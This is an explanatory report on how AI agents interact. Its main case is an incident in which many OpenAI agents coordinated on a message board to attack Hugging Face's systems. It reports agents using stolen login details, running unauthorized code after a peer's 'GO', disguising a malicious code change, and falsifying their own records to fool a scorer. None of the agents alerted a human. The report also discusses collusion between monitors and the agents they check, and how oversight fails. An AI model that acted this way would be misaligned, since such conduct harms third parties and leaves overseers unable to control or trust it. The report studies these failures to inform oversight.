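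The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could be the *owner* of something, ask others to *hold* off from changing it, or *veto* a plan. In one case, a file that belonged to agent B disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only B was supposed to do so. D looked at how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D.

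The rules didn't always work well. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too short for anyone to answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work.

Nobody could enforce a hold, but agents often had good reason to respect one, since two agents that overwrite each other's work both lose. A hold is therefore easier to keep than a promise in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by breaking it. Agents have more reason to ignore a hold when they lose a lot by waiting.

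#### Signatures after an impersonation

Anyone on the board could post under any name. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent, and set off an action that nobody wanted. A different agent worried that someone might impersonate an agent on purpose.

The agents responded by signing messages with private keys. The first public key appeared at 7:33, and within two and a half hours at least 19 agents had posted one. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, 90 of them with the first key. One agent said it would sign only high-stakes messages, such as permission to go ahead with a plan.

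The signature scheme couldn't show who was behind a name, because no trusted party had checked the first claim to that name. It also protected only agents that checked the signatures. At least one agent considered verifying a signature but didn't. It noted that the message seemed to come from an agent called FreshX and acted on it, telling the others that it had signed authorization. An unchecked signature can do more harm than no signature if it makes a false message look official.

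### Help, pressure and sacrifice

Agents on the board mostly shared what they found without getting anything in return. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another if the other did the same, but these made up very little of the traffic. Several agents passed on their knowledge as their runs were ending.

Some agents took larger risks by running experiments that could ruin their own task, for example by disabling a program they needed, so that others could learn from the result. One noted that it would no longer be running when the result arrived, but that the experiment would be altruistic. Another announced a dangerous test and never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

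The agents also pressured each other to do this. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent to recruit others that had little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds, adding "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It apparently went ahead, though the investigators aren't certain.

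An agent with a very large budget left also hesitated. Others urged it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

The agents were asking each other to end their runs for the sake of a project. This is almost the opposite of peer-preservation, in which agents try to keep each other running.

How much concern for others such a sacrifice requires depends on what the agent gives up. Many of the agents that took these risks believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because their records showed that they had seen the data through the shortcut. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 1,200 agents, including the one that runs it. If that agent gives the others' success a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1, the experiment is worth running when

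0.001 + *w* × 1,199 × 0.001 > *c*

where *c* is the chance of passing that it gives up. An agent that gives up a 30% chance needs a weight of about 0.25. One that had only a 1% chance to begin with needs a weight of less than 0.01. The numbers are invented, but they show why a sacrifice by an agent with almost nothing to lose is weak evidence of concern.

At least one agent decided against an experiment because the benefit seemed too small for the risk. Agent 49903 had come up with one of the main types of experiment, and several others had tried it. The agent prepared its own version but removed it minutes before submitting its work.

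The investigators didn't notice any free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while urging others to do work that would help everyone. Agents did prefer work that also helped with their own tasks, and a few worked only on those tasks. But the investigators could have missed some free-riders, because their twelve systematic searches of the records included one for agents helping peers but none for free-riding. Posting a discovery also took very little effort, which makes the sharing less surprising than the risky experiments.

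Even so, it contrasts with Yadav and colleagues' game, where o3 withheld information despite instructions to help the group. In July, nobody had told the agents to help each other.

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
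|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning help | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, so the exact figures may be wrong, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large enough that a fair number of errors wouldn't close it.

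### Refusals, vetoes and silence

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI says that "some agents" walked away and quotes two pieces of reasoning, including one in which an agent calls the attack "clearly unethical". Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say how many agents refused, but refusals were evidently rare.

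The agents did respect one ethical objection. An agent had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might manipulate a real person, so it asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Another agent vetoed it on those grounds, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had probably joined the attack itself, so it seems to have considered it wrong to manipulate a person but not to break into a company's systems.

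Approval from a peer could also remove an agent's doubts. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. The second agent had no more right to approve the action than the first. A valid signature wouldn't have helped, because it would have confirmed only who sent the message, not whether the sender had any authority.

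In all the records, no agent told a person what was going on, though between three and six considered it. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few reported problems to the board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the call to the other agents.

So the agents could recognize a problem and raise an alarm, but they raised it with each other. Giving agents an obvious way to contact a person would solve part of this, but it wouldn't help with an agent that treats reporting as someone else's job.

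### Why did they cooperate?

The agents' shared goal explains much of their behavior. Most of them were stuck on an impossible task, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

A shared goal explains the lack of free-riding less well, since an agent could use the solution whether or not it had helped to find it.

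The agents were also nearly identical, since about 95% ran on the same internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidential decision theory would give such agents a reason to contribute. But in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, agents appeal to fairness, their peers and the collective rather than to their similarity. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity did little to increase cooperation in groups of more than two.

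Similarity may better explain how quickly the agents understood and joined each other. They often understood messages that seem too cryptic for an outsider, perhaps because they had the same training and similar tasks. Their similarity also makes it harder to tell why they joined the attack. After one agent confirmed a way in, the share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. They may have been following one another, or each may have seen the same news and reached the same conclusion separately, as trading programs do.

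OpenAI's favoured explanation for how the communication began is that its models were trained to cooperate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the company trains its models to divide work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a way to communicate and training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run for the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Agents had also used an earlier message board while the model was in training.

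OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with the official tool, where cooperation is rewarded. This is plausible, and would also explain why agents so readily accepted assignments from strangers. But it is the company's inference, and Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate it. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, only one with the tool, and compare how often each contacts other agents when it should be working alone.

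*Concern for peers* has the least support. Some agents wrote about fairness and altruism, and 21 of the 100 joiners gave reasons of this kind. But a model trained to collaborate might write the same things, and its written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. Many of the sacrifices were small by the agents' own estimates, and some came only after pressure. The best evidence for concern would be an agent that still expected to pass but made a large sacrifice, without being urged to, for others it would never meet again. The published examples don't clearly include such a case.

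The agents' shared goal and their training can together explain most of what happened. The goal gave them a reason to join the project, and the training may have given them a habit of sharing and of treating other agents' requests as instructions. If this explanation is right, agents with different goals would share less, and agents trained without the collaboration tool would be slower to accept assignments. Nobody has published either comparison.

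### Messages on a public wiki

Copying could explain some of the structure of groups that agents form, without assuming that the agents have goals or concern for one another. In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their closed working environments, and they began using it to help each other pass a timed test. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent lasted only about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

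The wiki's complete record is public and includes both what each agent wrote and what it could see beforehand. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used it to test whether agents were copying what they could see. They built three simple models of copying, each with a single adjustable number. The models reproduced how many agents gathered on each page, how often agents used particular pieces of names, and how each page had a consistent style distinct from that of other pages.

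An older model, which the economist Herbert Simon described in 1955, shows how copying can have such effects. Applied to a wiki, it works like this:

1. With a small probability μ, a new agent starts a new page.
2. Otherwise, it picks one of the earlier messages at random and posts on the same page.

Pages with more messages are more likely to attract the next one, so an early lead grows. If a page receives its first message when there are *s* messages on the whole wiki, its expected size when there are *t* messages is roughly

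(*t*/*s*)¹⁻ᵘ

where *u* stands for μ. If μ is 0.1, a page that starts with the 10th message has about 63 messages by the time the wiki has 1,000. A page that starts with the 500th has about two. The older page needn't be any better, and no agent has to judge which page is best.

Some conventions in the Hugging Face incident seem to have spread by copying too. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but no others used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and told others how to use its mailbox. Other agents then set up mailboxes, and at least one wrote that it was copying a convention it had just seen. That agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

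Copying explains where agents posted and what they called themselves better than it explains why they helped. An agent could have copied the answers it found on the wiki and left nothing behind. It also could not expect a favour in return after its hour was up, because it would no longer remember the help it had given or the agents it had helped. Still, an agent might add an answer because every page it sees is full of answers. An experimenter could separate this kind of copying from a general tendency to help by showing some agents a page with only unanswered questions and seeing whether they reply.

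## Why is it hard for people to oversee what machines say to each other?

Human oversight is people's ability to see, understand, stop and answer for what a system does. People who negotiate directly can do all of this because they hear the conversation, can walk out, and can answer questions about it later. When agents negotiate for them, they can do none of it unless somebody arranges it in advance. Any of these abilities can also be missing while others are in place. A company may store every message its agents send but read none of them, or read an alarming message but have no way to stop the agent that receives it.

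### More than anyone can read

The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 forty-hour weeks, to read them all. Keeping up as they arrived would have required about ten people reading at any given time, day and night, for five days.

The messages were also the smaller part of the record. Many of the about 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed were millions of tokens long. If each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 31 years of full-time work, for all of them.

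The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which managed other agents. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to get through 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one.

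The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have done the work in the time available.

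Reading a random sample is much cheaper. Suppose a share *q* of all messages is harmful. The chance that *n* random messages include none of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Reading a random sample of messages can reveal common problems but is a poor way to rule out rare ones. If a fraction *q* of messages are harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* messages contains none of them falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. So someone who reads 300 messages, which takes five hours, and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the messages are harmful. But 1% of 70,000 messages is still 700, and an agent needs only one to pass on a stolen password.

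### Messages for readers who already know

A person may read a message and still not understand it. The first message on the agents' board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It meant that an agent wanted suggestions because it couldn't complete its task. No other part of the program used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit. The "zz" was there to put the message at the top, because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order.

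Similar training and tasks may have helped the other agents understand such messages at once, because a message only has to supply what its reader doesn't already know. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely meanings takes about ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a reader's training and task have already ruled out all but eight meanings, three answers are enough. Agents that share a lot of background can therefore write very short messages without trying to hide their meaning, but a person without that background can't fill in what the messages leave out.

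The investigators made this kind of mistake themselves. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. Ordinary words caused trouble too. On the board, a "poisoned" agent was one that had already seen the answer to its task in a way it thought the scorer would penalize. A security engineer would probably think somebody had corrupted the agent's data.

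This vocabulary developed within days, while the agents were working. Training can change a language much more, an effect researchers call *language drift*. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to negotiate in English and then to improve by practising. When both partners kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers let only one of them learn. The programs were rewarded for good deals, whether or not people could read their messages.

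Penalizing messages that look unlike normal English isn't enough to prevent drift, because a message can remain fluent while its words change meaning, as Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela showed in 2019. They got the best results by also tying the words to images, so that a word for a dog still had to fit a picture of a dog. These experiments used small models with narrow tasks. They show that drift can happen when training rewards only success, but give little evidence of how fast it happens in today's models, which start with a far better command of English.

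### Faster than anyone can react

People also have to be able to stop an exchange between machines before it does harm. The best-documented case of machines acting too fast for people to stop them is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

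At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. But volume includes every trade, even when programs pass the same contracts back and forth. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 2,700 instead of 900, even if no new buyer has arrived. Volume did rise as prices fell, and the program sold some 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

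The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and began to recover. No decision made during those 13 minutes ended the fall. The computers were following a rule people had set long before, to pause trading if waiting orders threatened to move the price by more than 6 points, or about half a percent.

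A stop of this kind works only where it applies, and while the E-mini was recovering, the prices of some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The event lasted 36 minutes, and the regulators published their findings nearly five months later, on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

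The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that automated trading has improved markets in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of unusual stress worse. Language-model agents are much slower than trading programs, but they can still be too fast for a supervisor to keep up. In the first three hours of the Hugging Face message board, a new message appeared about every nine seconds.

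### When no single agent misbehaves

Watching for programs that start behaving strangely might not have prevented the crash of May 6, 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with the accounts involved, for that day and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling, which was harmless on ordinary days, did not change when prices collapsed. Together with slower traders who played a similar role, these traders never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

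Tsvetkova and colleagues make the general point that nobody can necessarily deduce what a group will do from how its members behave. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify the ways in which groups of agents can go wrong. They distinguish three outcomes:

- *Miscoordination*, when agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- *Conflict*, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
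- *Collusion*, when agents cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete.

They also list seven factors that make these outcomes more likely. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A seller's agent hides a fault from a buyer's agent |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group | A popular account repeats a false claim |
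| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Owners keep the pricing agents that avoid price wars |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | The selling program in the flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises | Two agents abandon a deal that would help both |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several agents each carry out one harmless-looking step of a break-in |
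| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attack | An impostor posts under another agent's name |

The categories overlap, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and the Hugging Face incident doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It was closest to collusion, but OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone rather than to compete. The list is most useful as an argument for testing agents together, because every risk in the table depends on how agents affect each other and developers have mostly tested one model at a time.

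### A harm that nobody caused alone

These risks also make it hard to say who should be held responsible for the result. Suppose a supplier has 1,200 vaccine doses to sell each week. Four pharmacies usually buy 200 each, and on Friday a clinic buys the 200 it needs. All five buyers use agents.

1. On Monday, one pharmacy's agent orders 300 doses because it expects a busy week.
2. The second pharmacy's agent notices that the supplier's stock is lower than usual. It forecasts a shortage and orders 300 to be safe.
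3. The third and fourth agents see an even lower stock and do the same.
4. On Friday, the supplier has nothing left, and the clinic turns patients away.

If only one pharmacy had ordered extra, 300 doses would have remained, more than the clinic needed. So no extra order caused the shortage by itself. If three pharmacies had ordered extra and one had not, 100 doses would have remained, and the clinic would still have run short. Each pharmacy can therefore point out that not ordering extra would not have prevented the shortage, given what the others ordered. The first order did set off the rest, but stocking up for a busy week is not unusual.

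The supplier sold to whoever asked first, as usual. If all four pharmacies used the same model, its developer was the only party connected to every extra order. But a developer who tested the agent alone would have seen it respond sensibly to low stock. Each principal could read its own agent's complete record and find no mistake.

Hammond and colleagues describe two legal difficulties with such cases. First, it may be unclear whether anyone is liable for even a single agent's action if neither its user nor its developer intended the harm or should have expected it. Second, if several parties are liable, somebody has to divide the responsibility among them. An existing rule, joint and several liability, helps with the second problem by letting a victim claim the full amount from any one of the liable parties, but it doesn't help if none of them was at fault.

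The flash crash shows how long the question of responsibility can stay open. When the findings came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and blamed nervous markets, thin trading, the selling program and the links between markets (Chilton, 2010). Nearly five years later, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Sarao had used programs to place large orders just before the crash while planning to cancel them, and the CFTC concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance in orders. The two accounts are compatible, since one person's fake orders can do a lot of damage in a market that is already fragile. But the regulators' first account did not mention Sarao, even though they had the trading records.

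### Using AI to watch AI

When agents send too many messages too quickly for people to read, the natural solution is to have an AI system monitor the agents and alert a person when something looks wrong, but that system may be much like the agents it monitors.

The simplest version of the problem is a shared blind spot. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *p* of harmful messages, and ρ measures how closely their mistakes go together, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

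*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and if they are copies that make the same mistakes, the second monitor adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to a monitor and the agent it checks. An agent that takes an action has usually judged it acceptable, and a copy of that agent reading the record may well reach the same judgement.

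A monitor may also take the agent's side without meaning to. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to private code and gave it an innocent description. An analysis agent running on one of the models involved wrote up the episode but didn't make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying.

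Deliberate deception is harder to check. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. Ajeya Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team doesn't believe it did, but can't confirm this. Peer-preservation experiments give some reason for concern, because models protected other models while doing jobs much like a monitor's.

Hammond and colleagues argue that safety methods in which one AI system checks another work only if the systems don't pursue the same objective. An overseer rewarded for satisfying people might learn to describe what people expect to see instead of what the system it checks did. Some researchers, such as Eric Drexler, think developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by giving the systems different training, designs and objectives and by limiting their contact. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few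 studies have tested how well safety methods withstand collusion.

A monitor trained differently from the models it watches should share fewer of their blind spots, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A person can also test the monitor by planting messages known to be harmful and counting how many it catches. This measures mistakes well, but it is less reliable if the monitor can tell planted messages from real ones.

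Even an honest monitor's figures depend on how it interprets the question. When Wijk and colleagues had a model look for agents that wanted to tamper with their own records, the share it found was at least 20%. Earlier searches with looser criteria had found about 50%.

### Are the machines the problem, or the institutions?

Machines are arguably easier to oversee than people. A computer can save every message between two agents, with its sender and time, while a conversation between two people in a corridor usually leaves no record. An operator can also rerun an agent in the same situation, or halt a thousand agents with one command. If people still fail to notice what agents are doing, the organisations that run the agents may be at fault.

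Much of the evidence from July supports this view. The investigators could trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it, often with the reasoning behind it, which no investigator of a human conspiracy could hope for. Volume was not a serious obstacle to noticing the attack either. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the activity on the board concerned Hugging Face. Suppose a reader had picked messages at random and understood only one in five of those about the attack. Each message would have had a 12% chance of giving it away, and the chance of missing it in 50 messages would have been

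0.88⁵⁰ ≈ 0.002

So one person could almost certainly have discovered the attack in less than an hour, if anyone had been reading.

OpenAI had also received warnings. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal system, and the company began a security investigation the next day. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. It approved new experiments on July 7, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

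OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it now watches its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. In October, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company said it had since extended the monitoring's coverage.

Financial regulation has similar gaps. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* reports that the exchange company CME could see most trading in both US government bonds and the futures based on them, but no regulator could. The records existed, so a technical obstacle doesn't explain the gap.

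Better management would have brought investigators in sooner, but it wouldn't have made the messages easier to understand. Wijk and colleagues had nearly complete records, generous computing power and the company's help, and they were still unsure what some messages meant and why some agents acted as they did.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of what it had done. The examples the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Hammond and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which can work by storing with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who later changes an old entry would have to change every code after it. This protects the record from later editing, but it can't help if an entry was false from the start.

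Replaying events is also difficult. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a second run usually produces different text, and with 1,200 agents answering each other, small differences would soon lead to a different conversation. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the main model involved, so its own researchers couldn't run it again either. OpenAI's choice was probably reasonable, but it removed a supposed advantage of studying machines, which is that they can be run again.

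Agents are easiest to stop when one organisation runs them all, as OpenAI did. Hugging Face could only block those agents from its own systems. In the vaccine example, no one has the authority to stop all five buyers or the information to know that they should be stopped. A shared log would help, but it would expose each principal's business to the others. A shopper wouldn't want a retailer to see the highest price the shopper's agent would pay. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for ways to monitor agents that protect privacy, and they expect private companies to provide too few monitoring tools without government support.

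Cotra doubts that tighter security will be enough, even in a well-run company. She told Axios that relying on it is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable within six months. She wants common rules for all developers, but she thinks the remedy also requires training models that aren't inclined to cheat.

Organisations could run drills to find out how much of the difficulty comes from their own management. An operator could stage a harmless incident among its agents without telling the staff who monitor them, then measure how long the staff take to notice, explain and stop it. If well-prepared teams noticed the incident quickly but still couldn't explain what the agents had been doing, they would need something other than better management.

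## What laws and technical standards apply?

Suppose a hotel's agent agrees with a linen supplier's agent to buy 400 cotton sheets at $18 each, or $7,200 in total, and nobody at either company reads the exchange. A week later, 400 polyester sheets arrive. Contract law is fairly clear about who must pay. It helps less with proving what the agents told each other, and most of the newer laws on AI either don't cover a deal like this or don't apply yet.

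### Who has to honour the deal?

The contract binds the hotel and the supplier, not their agents. In the US, this follows from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state laws from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats this rule word for word. New York, the one exception, has its own law on electronic signatures. A federal act of 2000 also recognises contracts that electronic agents make.

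A contract normally requires two parties who intend to make it. According to the drafters' official comments, that intention comes from the decision to program and use the machine. The drafters treated an agent as a tool, so its acts count as the acts of whoever uses it. Even in 1999, they thought programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to adapt the definition of an agent if that happened.

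The Act establishes that there is a contract, but it leaves most of the rest to ordinary contract law. Who pays for the sheets depends on what went wrong:

- *The warehouse packed the wrong sheets.* The supplier broke the contract. Under US sales law, the hotel can reject the sheets if it tells the supplier within a reasonable time.
- *The supplier's agent described polyester sheets as cotton.* The description can become part of the bargain, so the supplier is still responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
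- *The hotel's agent ordered polyester by mistake.* The hotel probably has to pay. The Act lets a person who makes a mistake while ordering from a machine cancel in some circumstances, but this protection doesn't cover a mistake by the person's own agent. The law of mistake applies instead, and it rarely helps a buyer whose error the seller had no reason to notice.
- *The order changed from 400 sheets to 4,000 on the way.* If the companies had agreed on a procedure for catching such changes, the hotel followed it, and the supplier would have caught the change by following it too, the hotel can cancel.

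UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an agent's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

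The model law also has an optional article on surprises. Suppose the supplier's agent accepts 18 cents a sheet instead of $18. The hotel can't hold the supplier to that price if two conditions are met:

1. The supplier could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept it.
2. The hotel knew, or should have known, that the supplier didn't expect it.

The second condition is hard to apply when nobody at the hotel saw the price. The hotel's agent may have had market data showing that 18 cents was absurd, but it is unclear whether that means the hotel knew. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind in such cases, but left the question to judges.

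Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one firm's trading program sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market price, with no person involved. The majority considered what the seller's programmer had known, and upheld the contracts because he hadn't written the program to take advantage of a mistake by the buyers. This test works less well for a language-model agent than for a program whose author chose its pricing rules, because the model's developer has probably never heard of the hotel and the hotel's staff may have written only "buy sheets at a good price".

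The model law has no force until a country enacts it. The September 1 version of UNCITRAL's table of enactments (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for automated contracting, so it records no enactments of the model law, though a country could have used the text without being listed.

The hotel might be able to recover its losses from the company that built its agent, depending on their contract and on other law, such as product liability. Neither the model law nor the US Act decides this. Businesses can settle some questions in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved their draft of May 28.

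Proof may be the bigger problem. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* asks what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority. AAA-ICDR runs arbitration services, so it has an interest in such disputes, but the question is a good one. If the two companies' records differ, a court has to decide which to accept. If the supplier's agent belonged to an anonymous account, the hotel may have a valid claim but no identifiable defendant.

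### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than settle disputes over a sale. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI used as a safety component in certain products. An agent that screened the hotel's job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that bought its linen probably would not.

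Two of the high-risk duties matter most for dealings between agents:

- *Logging.* Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, as the Future of Life Institute shows in its online edition of the Act.
- *Human oversight.* Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it.

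Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful uses of AI | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 (2027 for models already on the market) |
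| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for systems already on the market) |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for hiring, education and similar uses | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028, postponed from August 2, 2027 |

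Most high-risk systems on the market before their new date will be exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the European Commission had published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models but had not finished its guidance for high-risk systems.

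The duties already in force do little for the two linen agents. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI protects people, but none took part in the exchange. A marker on the supplier's messages would show the hotel's agent only that a machine wrote them. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems.

#### One system, one overseer

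The logging and oversight duties would fit agents poorly even if they applied today, because they deal with one system at a time. If both agents were high-risk systems that complied fully, the hotel's log might show that its agent asked for "standard hotel sheets", meaning cotton, while the supplier's log showed that its agent took this to mean polyester. Each log would look fine alone, and the Act doesn't require the companies to show them to each other.

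Oversight has the same limit, since a hotel manager can stop the hotel's agent but not the supplier's. In the vaccine example from the previous section, five competent overseers could each have watched one buyer's agent without noticing that the combined orders would leave a clinic with nothing.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes a related criticism of the logging used when people and AI work together. Ordinary logs record inputs, outputs, times and errors, but the paper argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from misunderstandings nobody repaired. It doesn't study agents dealing with each other, but the same problem seems likely to arise there.

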